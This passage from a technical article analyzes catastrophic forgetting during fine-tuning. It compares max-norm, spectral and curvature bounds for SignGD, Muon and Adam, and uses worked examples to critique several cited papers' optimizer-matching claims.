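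$$L_{\text{old}}(W_0 + \Delta) \le \frac{m}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_{\max}^2\,\|x\|_1^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad L_{\text{old}}(W_0 + \Delta) \le \frac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2^2\,\|x\|_2^2.$$

Both proofs start from the exact damage, $\tfrac12\|\Delta x\|_2^2$. Each output changes by at most $\|\Delta\|_{\max}\|x\|_1$. Squaring this, summing over the $m$ outputs and halving gives the max-norm bound. The length of $\Delta x$ is at most $\|\Delta\|_2\|x\|_2$, and squaring and halving this gives the spectral bound.

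Neither proof depends on how $\Delta$ was produced, so the bounds hold for any optimizer, any number of new examples and any stopping point. Each bound depends on the old input only through its norm. Averaging over a set of old examples therefore bounds their average loss, and the only information needed about the inputs is the average of $\|x\|_1^2$ or $\|x\|_2^2$.

The bounds assume that the old answer was right. If it had an error $e$, the change in the old loss also includes the term $e\cdot\Delta x$, which can be as large as $\|e\|_2\|\Delta\|_2\|x\|_2$. For small corrections this term can dominate, and the bound then shrinks only in proportion to the norm of $\Delta$, not its square.

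### Which exact fit has the lowest bound

As the previous section showed, any correction that fits the new example exactly satisfies

$$\|\Delta\|_{\max} \ge \frac{\|r_0\|_\infty}{\|z\|_1}, \qquad \|\Delta\|_2 \ge \frac{\|r_0\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

Among all exact fits, SignGD's correction has the smallest max norm and Muon's has the smallest spectral norm, so SignGD's minimizes the max-norm bound and Muon's minimizes the spectral-norm bound. This argument does not depend on the old input $x$, so each correction minimizes its bound for every $x$.

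### What a smaller budget leaves unlearned

Fine-tuning doesn't have to fit the new example exactly. Qu and colleagues also ask how low the new-task loss can go if the norm of the correction is at most $\rho$.

Under a max-norm budget, each output is a separate problem. A row whose entries are at most $\rho$ can move its output by any amount up to $\rho\|z\|_1$, so the best it can do is close the gap by that much. Under a spectral budget, $\Delta z$ can be any vector of length up to $\rho\|z\|_2$, and the best choice points along $r_0$. The lowest losses are

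$$\mathcal{E}_{\max}(\rho) = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^m \big(|(r_0)_i| - \rho\|z\|_1\big)_+^2, \qquad \mathcal{E}_2(\rho) = \frac12\big(\|r_0\|_2 - \rho\|z\|_2\big)_+^2,$$

where the subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero. The smallest budgets that allow an exact fit are the two minimum norms from above.

In the running example, $z = (2,1,1)$ and $r_0 = (3,4)$. An exact fit requires an update with a max norm of at least 1 and a spectral norm of at least 2.04. The next table shows the lowest new-task loss under smaller limits on each norm. The last column applies to both bounds, since each grows with the square of its norm.

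| Share of the exact-fit budget | New-task loss, max-norm budget | New-task loss, spectral budget | Bound on old-task loss, relative to exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 25% | 6.5 | 7.03 | 6% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.13 | 25% |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.78 | 56% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The first half of the budget removes at least three quarters of the new-task loss and accounts for a quarter of the upper bound on forgetting. The last quarter of the budget removes at most 6 percent of the new-task loss and accounts for 44 percent of the bound. Because the loss is squared, each further unit of budget removes less new-task loss as the error shrinks, and raises the bound by more than the previous unit did.

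With very small steps, both optimizers follow these optimal curves in their native norms. In the example, SignGD raises every weight at the same rate until the first output reaches its target, at a max norm of 0.75, and then raises only the weights in the second row. Muon moves in a straight line from zero to its final correction. So if training stops early, each optimizer has reached the lowest new-task loss possible for a correction of that size in its native norm.

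### How much more budget the other optimizer needs

Muon's correction in the example has a max norm of 1.33, against a minimum of 1, and SignGD's has a spectral norm of 2.17, against a minimum of 2.04. Qu and colleagues call such ratios mismatch inflation factors. In general,

$$\frac{\|\Delta_{\text{Muon}}\|_{\max}}{\|\Delta_{\text{SignGD}}\|_{\max}} = \frac{\|z\|_1\|z\|_\infty}{\|z\|_2^2}, \qquad \frac{\|\Delta_{\text{SignGD}}\|_2}{\|\Delta_{\text{Muon}}\|_2} = \frac{\sqrt{\|z\|_0}\,\|z\|_2}{\|z\|_1},$$

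where $\|z\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries of $z$. The residual cancels, so only the shape of the new input matters. Both factors equal one when all the nonzero entries of $z$ have the same absolute value, and both exceed one otherwise. In that case there is a range of budgets that only one of the two exact fits satisfies. A max-norm limit of 1.2, for instance, allows SignGD's correction in the example but not Muon's.

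For an input with $n$ entries, Qu and colleagues bound Muon's factor by $n$ and SignGD's by $\sqrt n$. Muon's factor cannot actually get near $n$ when $n$ is large. Lara Benitez (2026), in *A Sharp Norm Inequality and Buzano's Inequality via Determinants*, proved that

$$\|z\|_1\|z\|_\infty \le \frac{1+\sqrt n}{2}\,\|z\|_2^2,$$

and that no smaller constant works. Equality holds for an input with one entry of 1 and all the others equal to $1/(1+\sqrt n)$. With 4,096 inputs, Muon's worst factor is thus 32.5, not 4,096. With three inputs it is 1.37, so the example's 1.33 is already close to the worst case.

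SignGD's factor can come arbitrarily close to $\sqrt n$, which is 64 for 4,096 inputs, when one entry dominates and the rest are tiny but not zero. This is because SignGD changes the weights on the tiny entries as much as the weight on the large one. If one entry is 1 and the other 4,095 are 0.0001, SignGD's factor is about 45 and Muon's is 1.4. In Muon's worst case, Muon's factor is 32.5 and SignGD's is 1.4.

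These are extreme inputs. If the 4,096 entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, Muon's factor is typically about 3 and SignGD's about 1.25. Because the bounds depend on squared norms, Muon's factor raises the max-norm bound about ninefold, and SignGD's raises the spectral bound by a little more than half.

### The bounds beside the exact damage

The previous section computed the exact damage for the old inputs $(1,-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1,0)$. The table below sets both bounds beside it.

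| Old input | Optimizer | Max-norm bound | Spectral bound | Exact damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, −1) | SignGD | 9 | 7.03 | 0.78 |
| (1, −1, −1) | Muon | 16 | 6.25 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | SignGD | 4 | 4.69 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | Muon | 7.11 | 4.17 | 0.35 |

For both old inputs, the max-norm bound is smaller for SignGD and the spectral bound is smaller for Muon. These rankings hold for any old input, because $x$ contributes the same factor to both optimizers' bounds. But the exact damage depends on the direction of $x$, and it is smaller for Muon on one input and for SignGD on the other, so a smaller upper bound does not show that an optimizer forgets less.

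Both bounds are valid, so one could use the smaller of the two for each optimizer. This happens to rank the optimizers correctly for both inputs in the table, but it ranks them incorrectly for the old input $(0,1,0)$. For that input, the smaller bound is 1 for SignGD and 1.78 for Muon, although SignGD does more damage (0.78 against 0.35).

A correction can even have larger norms than both optimizers' corrections and do no damage at all. Let the old input be $(1,0,0)$, and take

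$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1.5 & 1.5 \\ 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends $(2,1,1)$ to $(3,4)$, so it fits the new example exactly. Its max norm of 2 gives a high bound of 4, and its spectral norm of 3.54 gives a high bound of 6.25, yet it doesn't change the old answer because its first column is zero. On the old input, the damage is 0.78 from SignGD's correction and 1.39 from Muon's.

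The bounds thus guarantee little forgetting when the norm is small, but they do not determine how much occurs when it is large. Relying on this guarantee can also limit learning on the new task. Suppose a developer wants the old loss to stay below 0.1 for every old input with the same Euclidean length as $(1,-1,-1)$. The spectral bound ensures this only if $\|\Delta\|_2$ is at most 0.26, and under that limit the new-task loss cannot fall below 9.54, from a starting value of 12.5. If the old input is $(1,-1,-1)$, however, Muon could have fitted the new example perfectly without any forgetting.

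### Corrections of equal norm can do different damage

The smallest exact fit in a given norm is not always unique. In the example, a max norm of 1 forces the second row of the correction to be $(1,1,1)$, because the second output must move by 4 and $\|z\|_1$ is 4. The first output only has to move by 3, so the first row can be $(0.75,0.75,0.75)$, $(1,0.5,0.5)$ or $(0.5,1,1)$, and the correction still has max norm 1. On the old input $(1,-1,-1)$, these three corrections cause damage of 0.78, 0.5 and 1.63 respectively, while the max-norm bound is 9 for each. SignGD produces the first correction, although the second does less damage on this input.

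Ties in the spectral norm have more structure. If an exact fit has the smallest possible spectral norm, then $z$ must be the input direction that it stretches most, and $r_0$ the corresponding output direction. Every such fit consequently has the form

$$\Delta = \frac{r_0z^\top}{\|z\|_2^2} + E, \qquad Ez = 0, \qquad r_0^\top E = 0, \qquad \|E\|_2 \le \frac{\|r_0\|_2}{\|z\|_2}.$$

The first term is Muon's correction. The added part $E$ moves the old output only at right angles to $r_0$, so by Pythagoras it adds $\tfrac12\|Ex\|_2^2$ to the damage. Muon's correction therefore does the least damage of all the smallest-spectral-norm fits, for every old input. It has no $E$ part because, by convention, zero singular values remain zero.

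For the old input $(1,-1,-1)$, one choice of $E$ gives approximately

$$\Delta \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1.94 & -0.44 & -0.44 \\ 0.63 & 1.37 & 1.37 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This correction fits the new example exactly and has the same spectral norm as Muon's, 2.04. Muon's correction does no damage on this input, while this one does 6.25, equal to the spectral bound. Therefore, no smaller upper bound holds for every correction that fits the new example and has this norm.

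### When the bounds are tight

For Muon's correction, the exact damage equals the spectral bound times the squared cosine of the angle between $x$ and $z$:

$$\text{damage} = \frac12\|\Delta_{\text{Muon}}\|_2^2\|x\|_2^2\cos^2(x,z).$$

The bound is tight when the old input is a multiple of the new one, and it becomes looser as their directions diverge. For $(1,-1,0)$ the squared cosine is 1/12, and multiplying the bound of 4.17 by it gives the exact damage of 0.35. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the squared cosine between two unrelated random directions averages 1/4,096, so the bound can exceed the typical damage by a factor of thousands. For any correction, the spectral bound is tight when $x$ lies along the direction that the correction stretches most.

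The corresponding formula for SignGD's correction and the max-norm bound has two factors:

$$\text{damage} = \frac{m}{2}\|\Delta_{\text{SignGD}}\|_{\max}^2\|x\|_1^2 \cdot \frac{\|r_0\|_2^2}{m\|r_0\|_\infty^2} \cdot \left(\frac{\mathrm{sign}(z)\cdot x}{\|x\|_1}\right)^2.$$

The last factor measures agreement in sign. It equals one when $x$ has the same sign as $z$ in every entry where $x$ is nonzero, or the opposite sign in every such entry. The middle factor equals one only if every output must change by the same magnitude. With $r_0 = (3,4)$ it is 0.78, because the bound treats both rows as if they were as large as the second. Even when the old and new inputs are identical, SignGD's max-norm bound is 16 and the damage is 12.5, while Muon's spectral bound is exactly 12.5. In a layer where a few outputs must change a lot and thousands must change very little, this factor alone can make the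 max-norm bound very loose. Replacing $m\|\Delta\|_{\max}^2$ with the sum of the squares of each row's own largest entry removes this looseness.

### Sparse and dense old inputs

For a given correction, which bound is smaller depends on how many entries of the old input are active. The max-norm bound is smaller when

$$\frac{\|x\|_1^2}{\|x\|_2^2} < \frac{\|\Delta\|_2^2}{m\,\|\Delta\|_{\max}^2}.$$

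The left side is an effective count of active entries. If $k$ entries of $x$ have the same absolute value and the rest are zero, it equals $k$. It ranges from 1, when $x$ has a single nonzero entry, to $n$, when all entries have the same absolute value. The right side is at most $n$, so the spectral bound is at least as good when the left side equals $n$. For a sparse old input, the max-norm bound is better if the right side is large enough.

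For SignGD's correction in the example, the right side is 2.34. The max-norm bound is therefore smaller for $(1,-1,0)$, which has two nonzero entries, and larger for $(1,-1,-1)$, which has three. For Muon's correction, the right side is 1.17, so the max-norm bound is smaller only when one entry makes up nearly all of the old input.

The differences grow with the size of the matrix. The examples below again use a 4096×4096 correction that adds 0.001 either to every weight (spectral norm 4.096) or only to the diagonal weights (spectral norm 0.001). The sparse old input has one entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere, and the dense old input is all ones.

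| Weights changed | Old input | Max-norm bound | Spectral bound | Exact damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sparse | 0.002 | 8.4 | 0.002 |
| All | Dense | 34,360 | 34,360 | 34,360 |
| Diagonal only | Sparse | 0.002 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000005 |
| Diagonal only | Dense | 34,360 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

When all the weights move together, the max-norm bound is exact for both inputs, and the spectral bound is about 4,000 times too high for the sparse one. When only the diagonal moves, the spectral bound is exact for both inputs, and the max-norm bound is too high by a factor of 4,096 for the sparse input and almost 17 million for the dense one. If every weight instead changes by 0.001 with random signs, the spectral norm is about 0.128 and the right side of the inequality is about 4, so the max-norm bound is smaller only for old inputs with fewer than about four active entries.

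### Several new examples, and Muon as implemented

The bounds hold for corrections from any amount of new data, but the result that each optimizer minimizes its own bound is proved only for one new example. Gunasekar and colleagues show by counterexample that with two examples, steepest descent can fail to find the exact fit that is smallest in its own norm.

The result is cleaner for classification with the exponential loss. This loss never reaches zero, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that, when the classes are linearly separable and the steps are small enough, steepest descent in any norm approaches the largest possible margin in that norm, which is the highest score on the hardest example that a weight matrix of a given norm can achieve. Equivalently, if the weights are rescaled so that the lowest score is 1, their norm approaches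 the smallest that gives every example a score of at least 1.

That result covers exact steepest descent. Practical Muon divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm plus a small constant, $10^{-7}$ by default, to avoid division by zero, and then runs a fixed number of Newton–Schulz rounds. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that with these two changes Muon approaches the largest margin in the Frobenius norm instead, as gradient descent does. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the input to the Newton–Schulz rounds is tiny. Each round multiplies a tiny singular value by about 3.44, so the usual five rounds multiply it by about 485, which is not enough to bring it up to one. The singular values therefore keep their original proportions, and the step is an ordinary gradient step.

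An example from Wu and colleagues gives an idea of the size of this penalty. The data consist of a single matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, and the score is the sum of each entry times its weight. The solution with the smallest Frobenius norm has 0.4 and 0.2 on its diagonal, while the one with the smallest spectral norm has 1/3 in both positions. Their spectral norms are 0.4 and 0.33, which would make the spectral bound on old-task loss 44 percent higher for the Frobenius solution.

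The theorem describes a limit that fine-tuning is unlikely to approach. At the default settings, Muon's steps become gradient steps only when the gradient's norm is far below $2\times10^{-10}$. For logistic loss without momentum and examples of norm one, the proof also requires a learning rate of at most about $8\times10^{-10}$, whereas Qu and colleagues' best rate for full Muon fine-tuning on mathematics problems was $5\times10^{-5}$. In the one-example model, the gradient has a single nonzero singular value, so practical Muon moves along the same line as idealized Muon and the issue does not arise.

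### Where the pretraining optimizer could enter

Like the exact formulas, the bounds do not depend on which optimizer produced $W_0$. Qu and colleagues' wording can obscure this, because they write that "matched" SignGD minimizes the max-norm bound and "matched" Muon the spectral bound. In the mathematics, the match is between the fine-tuning optimizer and the norm in the bound. Concluding that an Adam-trained model forgets less when fine-tuned with Adam requires the further premise that the max norm of the correction predicts damage to Adam-trained models better than the spectral norm does. That could be true if, for example, pretraining with Adam led to sparser inputs inside the network, but the one-layer model takes its inputs as given. Liu and colleagues offer a theory of why the pretraining optimizer matters, which they describe as "obtained under approximations".

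## From one layer to a whole network

The one-layer bounds assume the output is linear in the weights. In a language model, a correction to one matrix also changes the inputs to every later matrix through nonlinear operations, so $\tfrac12\|\Delta x\|_2^2$ no longer gives the exact damage. The usual substitute is a quadratic approximation of the old-task loss near the pretrained weights.

### The second-order expansion

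Stack all the weights of the network into one long vector $\theta$, with pretrained value $\theta_0$ and correction $\Delta\theta$. For a small correction,

$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \approx g^\top\Delta\theta + \tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H\,\Delta\theta.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the old-task loss at $\theta_0$, and $H$ is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The eigenvectors of $H$ are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. If pretraining ended at a minimum, $g$ is zero and no curvature is negative. Forgetting is then half the sum, over all eigenvectors, of the curvature times the squared length of the update along that eigenvector. Replacing every curvature with the largest one, $\lambda_{\max}$, gives

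$$L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0 + \Delta\theta) - L_{\text{old}}(\theta_0) \lesssim \tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|_2^2.$$

In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020) derived this bound for networks that learn one task after another. They used it to argue that networks should be trained to reach wide minima, where the curvature is low.

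The squared length $\|\Delta\theta\|_2^2$ is the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of the corrections to all the matrices. In the one-layer model with one old input $x$, the largest curvature is $\|x\|_2^2$, so the bound becomes $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|_F^2\|x\|_2^2$. This replaces the spectral norm in the spectral bound with the Frobenius norm, and it is never tighter. The two bounds are equal when the correction has rank one. For a 4096×4096 correction whose singular values are all equal, the Frobenius bound is 4,096 times larger.

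### Equal-sized updates, unequal damage

Suppose a model has two weights, and the old-task loss has curvature 100 along the first and 0.01 along the second. An update $(a, b)$ then raises the old-task loss by $\tfrac12(100a^2 + 0.01b^2)$.

| Update | Length | Rise in old-task loss | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0.06, 0.08) | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.5 |
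| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.005 | 50 |

The update $(0.1, 0)$ does 10,000 times as much damage as $(0, 0.1)$, even though the two have the same max, spectral and Frobenius norms when read as 1×2 matrices. The update $(0, 1)$ is ten times as long as $(0.1, 0)$ but does a hundredth of the damage.

The less a real update moves along the sharp directions, the looser the bound is. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested treating the update as random with respect to the old task's eigenvectors, since only the new task produces it. In a space with millions of dimensions, a random update has almost no component along a few sharp directions, so the average curvature predicts forgetting better than the largest curvature does. They nevertheless found that the bound correlated strongly with forgetting on two sequences of tasks built from MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits.

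They also varied the training settings for each task separately. "Stable" settings, which favor wide minima, included dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and a decaying learning rate. The forgetting score was 19.4 with ordinary settings on both tasks. It fell to 4.8 with stable settings on the old task alone, 12.5 with them on the new task alone, and 1.6 with them on both. The old task's curvature thus seems to matter a great deal, although the stable settings also tended to shorten the update by keeping the weights small.

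The assumption of random updates fared badly when Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, measured the directions directly. They wrote forgetting at a minimum as

$$\tfrac12 \times \text{alignment} \times \|\Delta\theta\|_2^2 \times \text{average curvature},$$

where the alignment is the curvature along the update divided by the average curvature over all directions. Random updates have an alignment of about one. In their experiments, the alignment of real updates was on the order of a thousand. Nearly 10 percent of the new-task update fell on the sharpest 0.06 percent of directions. This happened even when the old task was classifying photographs and the new one was judging the sentiment of sentences.

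Suppose a network has a million weights, and the loss has curvature 1 in 600 directions and zero in all the others. The average curvature along a random update is 0.0006, so the bound exceeds the actual increase in loss by a factor of about 1,700. If 10 percent of the update's squared length lies in the 600 curved directions, the curvature along the update is 0.1, and the bound is too high by a factor of only ten.

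Peng and colleagues attribute the alignment to depth. In a deep network, the old task's sharp directions and the new task's gradients both pass through the same weight matrices. Training on the old task makes these matrices close to low-rank, which confines both to the same small subspace. For networks of $L$ square linear layers of width $d$, the alignment at the first new-task step has an approximate lower limit of $Ld/(2r)$. For one layer, $r$ equals $d$ and the limit is only 0.5. For two layers, $r$ is the effective rank of the relation between old inputs and old targets, so a width of 1,000 and an effective rank of 10 give a limit of 100. The one-layer model therefore omits a major cause of forgetting in deep networks, which can occur even when the old and new data are dissimilar.

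### Curvature within a restricted set of updates

If fine-tuning can only move the weights within some subspace $S$, the sharpest direction outside $S$ no longer matters. Cosentino (2026), in *PLATE*, defines the restricted curvature $\lambda(S)$ as the largest curvature along any direction in $S$. For updates in $S$ of length at most $\rho$, and again with a zero gradient,

$$\text{forgetting} \le \tfrac12\,\lambda(S)\,\rho^2 + O(\rho^3),$$

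where the last term shrinks with the cube of the length. With no restriction, $\lambda(S) = \lambda_{\max}$ and the earlier bound returns.

In the two-weight example, allowing only the second weight to change lowers the relevant curvature from 100 to 0.01. But tilting the allowed line five degrees toward the first weight raises the curvature to 0.77, 77 times as high. Cosentino proves a general version of this under an assumption that links changes in the outputs to curvature. If a subspace allows any first-order change to the outputs on old inputs, some update in it causes forgetting at least proportional to the square of that change.

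Second derivatives take a lot of computation, so Cosentino also bounds the restricted curvature using the "drift" $\varepsilon(S)$. This is the largest root-mean-square change in the old outputs, to first order, that a unit-length update in $S$ can cause. The bound is $\lambda(S) \le \beta\,\varepsilon(S)^2$, where $\beta$ is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and equals 1 for half the squared error.

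This step is much less secure than the one before. The Hessian has a Gauss–Newton part, which comes from first-order changes in the outputs, and a residual part, which comes from the curvature of the network itself, and the proof drops the residual. Cosentino measured both parts along 1,890 directions in a network trained on MNIST. The Gauss–Newton part was typically about 0.3 percent of the size of the total curvature for random directions in the full network and for LoRA directions, and about 5 percent for the directions that PLATE allows. Limiting the Gauss–Newton part alone therefore doesn't guarantee a bound on forgetting. The test doesn't show how well the approximation works along the sharpest directions, since random directions mostly miss them.

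### Ranking methods by their bounds

A fine-tuning method with a lower curvature bound does not necessarily forget less. In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) compare the bounds of three methods: full fine-tuning, a method that protects the same number of directions in every layer, and their own, which protects more directions in layers they consider important. If all three updates have the same squared length $c$, each bound is $\tfrac12c$ times the largest curvature left unprotected. Nayak and colleagues argue that this curvature is highest for full fine-tuning and lowest for their method, and conclude that their method "achieves strictly less forgetting".

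As in the one-layer model, however, a smaller bound does not guarantee less forgetting. Suppose the old loss has curvatures 100, 10 and 1 in three directions, and every update has squared length 0.01. Protecting the sharpest direction lowers the bound from 0.5 to 0.05. But full fine-tuning might move along the flattest direction and raise the old loss by only 0.005, while the protected method moves along the middle one and raises it by 0.05.

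The equal-length assumption also leaves out that a protected method, which cannot update in certain directions, can need a longer update to learn the same task. In this example, an update 3.2 times as long would bring the protected method's bound back up to 0.5. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that equal length is "purely a theoretical device" and leave for future work a comparison of methods that have learned the task equally well.

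Their argument for giving important layers more protection assumes that importance correlates with curvature, but that correlation is not enough. Suppose one layer has curvatures 100, 50, 20 and 10, and another has 30, 25 and 5. Protecting the two sharpest directions in each layer leaves a maximum unprotected curvature of 20. Moving one unit of protection from the second layer to the first lowers the first layer's maximum to 10 but raises the second's to 25, so the bound gets worse.

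In practice, the method protects the top singular directions of the weight matrices, because decomposing the Hessian of a large model takes too much compute. Nayak and colleagues cite earlier work to support this substitution. They describe the relationship in one place as a correlation between the largest eigenvalues and the largest singular values, and in another as an overlap between the directions. Only an overlap between the directions would justify the substitution. The experiments with the method provide evidence that does not depend on the ranking.

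### From the Hessian to a layer's old inputs

The curvature bounds so far do not depend on the optimizer. To include it, Liu and colleagues simplify the Hessian until it depends only on the inputs to each layer. They drop the gradient term and treat each weight matrix $W$ separately. For the old data, let $x$ be the vector entering the layer, $y = Wx$ its output, and $\delta$ the gradient of the old-task loss with respect to $y$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $\delta x^\top$.

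They next replace the Hessian with the average product of the gradient with itself, known as the Fisher information matrix. With this replacement, a correction $\Delta W$ raises the old loss by about

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^\top\Delta W x)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over old data. If $\delta$ and $x$ are treated as unrelated, this becomes

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta Wx)^\top D\,(\Delta Wx)\big], \qquad D = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top].$$

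The last step replaces $D$ with a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves, up to a constant,

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\Delta Wx\|_2^2\big].$$

This is the exact one-layer damage, averaged over old inputs, except that $x$ now comes from inside the network.

Each replacement has a drawback. The Fisher matrix resembles the Hessian when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the next token, which is roughly true of a good language model. It fails in the one-layer model, where a perfect answer on the old task makes $\delta$ zero and therefore makes the estimated damage zero. Cosentino's MNIST measurements are another reason for caution about the Fisher matrix, because it is closely related to the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian.

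Removing $D$ treats every output of a layer as equally important to the loss. Peng and colleagues found evidence against this. Existing methods that protect old inputs left part of the alignment in place, and adding protection on the output side reduced forgetting by 8.1 percent.

### What the pretraining optimizer changes

Liu and colleagues label an optimizer $(\alpha, \beta)$ if its native norm measures a matrix's inputs in the $\alpha$-norm and its outputs in the $\beta$-norm:

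$$\|A\|_{\alpha,\beta} = \max_{x\ne0}\frac{\|Ax\|_\beta}{\|x\|_\alpha}.$$

Muon is $(2,2)$ and SignGD is $(1,\infty)$. Liu and colleagues count Adam as a variant of SignGD.

They pretrained versions of GPT-2-small, a language model with about 123 million weights, with AdamW and Muon, and found differences in the weights and the activations (the vectors that pass between layers). The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. It equals the ordinary rank when all nonzero singular values are equal and drops toward one when a single value dominates. Averaged over the linear layers, the stable rank was 65.75 for AdamW and 114.72 for Muon. Qu and colleagues saw the same tendency in the attention layers of a 561-million-parameter model. This is likely because each Muon step has nearly equal singular values, so the sum of many steps spreads over more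 directions.

Stable rank does not enter Liu and colleagues' theorem, which depends instead on the sparsity of the activations. They measured it as

$$s = \frac{\|x\|_1}{\sqrt n\,\|x\|_2}$$

for a vector with $n$ entries. Lower values mean sparser vectors, and $s^2n$ is the effective number of active entries from the one-layer bounds. A vector of 768 independent normal draws, for instance, has $s \approx 0.80$ and about 490 effectively active entries. In the GPT-2 models, the activations entering the layers were much sparser after training with AdamW than with Muon.

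Liu and colleagues explain this with the inequality $\|y\|_\beta \le \|W\|_{\alpha,\beta}\|x\|_\alpha$. They argue that an optimizer that controls $\|W\|_{\alpha,\beta}$ also regularizes the $\alpha$-norm of the input, and keeping the 1-norm small is known to produce sparse vectors. But the inequality alone does not imply a smaller input norm. For an output of a given size, a smaller $\|W\|_{\alpha,\beta}$ requires a larger $\|x\|_\alpha$, so the explanation is an intuition that needs support from measurements.

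To test it, they also trained models with optimizers they label $(1,1)$ and $(\infty,\infty)$, and reported sparser inputs whenever $\alpha = 1$. However, the appendix swaps the formulas for these two norms and derives both optimizers from the swapped formulas. The $(1,1)$ norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values, and the $(\infty,\infty)$ norm is its largest row sum. If the code follows the appendix, the sparser inputs came from the optimizer with $\alpha = \infty$, which contradicts the proposed pattern. The swap doesn't affect the measured difference between AdamW and Muon.

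### Four assumptions and a theorem

Liu and colleagues combine these pieces into a theorem about which optimizer forgets least. It has four assumptions:

1. Forgetting in a layer is $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[\|\Delta Wx\|_2^2]$.
2. The correction and the old inputs are aligned. For a given output norm $\beta$, there is some $\alpha$ for which $\mathbb{E}[\|\Delta Wx\|_\beta^2]$ equals $\|\Delta W\|_{\alpha,\beta}^2\,\mathbb{E}[\|x\|_\alpha^2]$ up to a constant factor.
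3. The new-task loss changes linearly, by $\langle\Delta W, G\rangle$, where $G$ is its gradient at the pretrained weights.
4. Pretraining with an $(\alpha_1,\beta_1)$ optimizer makes the $\alpha_1$-norm of the old inputs as small as it can be relative to their other norms, up to a constant factor. A fine-tuning optimizer does the same to the output change $\Delta Wx$ in its own $\beta$-norm.

The theorem applies to a fine-tuning optimizer with the same $\alpha$ as the pretraining optimizer and any $\beta$ of at least 2. At the same new-task loss, this optimizer causes at most a constant times as much forgetting as the best optimizer with any $\alpha$ and a $\beta$ between 1 and 2. Only the input norm therefore has to match between pretraining and fine-tuning.

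The proof follows the same reasoning as the one-layer bounds. Under assumptions 2 and 4, the estimated forgetting is the squared norm of the correction times a fixed quantity that depends on the old inputs. The pretraining optimizer determines the norm. By assumption 3, the optimizer native to that norm reaches a given new-task loss with the smallest correction, measured in that norm. This matched optimizer therefore minimizes the estimated forgetting, up to constant factors.

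The theorem does not fully prove how Adam and Muon compare on either a Muon-trained or an Adam-trained model. On a Muon-trained model, it shows that Muon is nearly optimal among optimizers with $\beta \le 2$, which excludes Adam ($\beta = \infty$). On an Adam-trained model, the comparison includes Muon, but the proof leaves out a factor of $m$, the number of outputs of a layer. Assumption 4 implies that an Adam-like update changes all $m$ outputs by similar amounts, so the squared length of the change is about $m$ times its largest squared entry. This is the same $m$ that appears in the max-norm bound.

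The constants also matter, because two optimizers can both be "near-optimal" in the theorem's sense even if one causes twice as much forgetting, a difference that a developer would care about. Li and colleagues found that AdamW consistently beat Muon for fine-tuning AdamW-trained models, while neither was consistently better on Muon-trained ones. This agrees with the theorem as stated, which does not cover Adam on a Muon-trained model.

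### From an upper bound to an estimate

The old inputs were given in the one-layer bounds, but Liu and colleagues claim that the pretraining optimizer shapes them. Their argument also needs assumption 2, because a small upper bound predicts less forgetting than other methods cause only if the actual damage stays close to the bound.

The one-layer model showed that such closeness is unusual for a single new example, but it is typical for a large batch of varied examples. If the gradient of a square matrix has full rank, an idealized Muon step is $\eta$ times a matrix that preserves all lengths. It therefore moves the output for every old input by exactly $\eta\|x\|_2$, which makes the spectral bound exact. For SignGD, the max-norm bound is exact when no gradient entry is zero and the old input has only one active entry $x_j$, because every output then moves by exactly $\eta|x_j|$. These cases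 make assumption 2 plausible for single steps, but steps can partly cancel or reinforce each other over a whole fine-tuning run.

The link between sparsity and forgetting depends entirely on this alignment assumption. Under assumption 1, the old inputs affect average damage only through their second-moment matrix $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$, which can be the same for sparse and dense inputs. Suppose one model's old inputs are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, which are as sparse as possible, and another's are $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, which are as dense as possible, with the two inputs equally likely in each model. Any correction $\Delta$ then does the same average damage to both models, $\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_F^2$. For a given linear reduction in the new-task loss, the least harmful correction is also the same in both, and it is a plain gradient step.

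In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, gradient descent forgot much more than Adam or Muon at the same level of learning. Real activations must therefore have more uneven second moments than those in this example, or the simplified formula omits something important. Pretraining could still affect forgetting by changing the second moments, for example if Adam made the same few entries active for most old inputs. A test of the theory would need to measure these moments as well as the sparsity of individual vectors.

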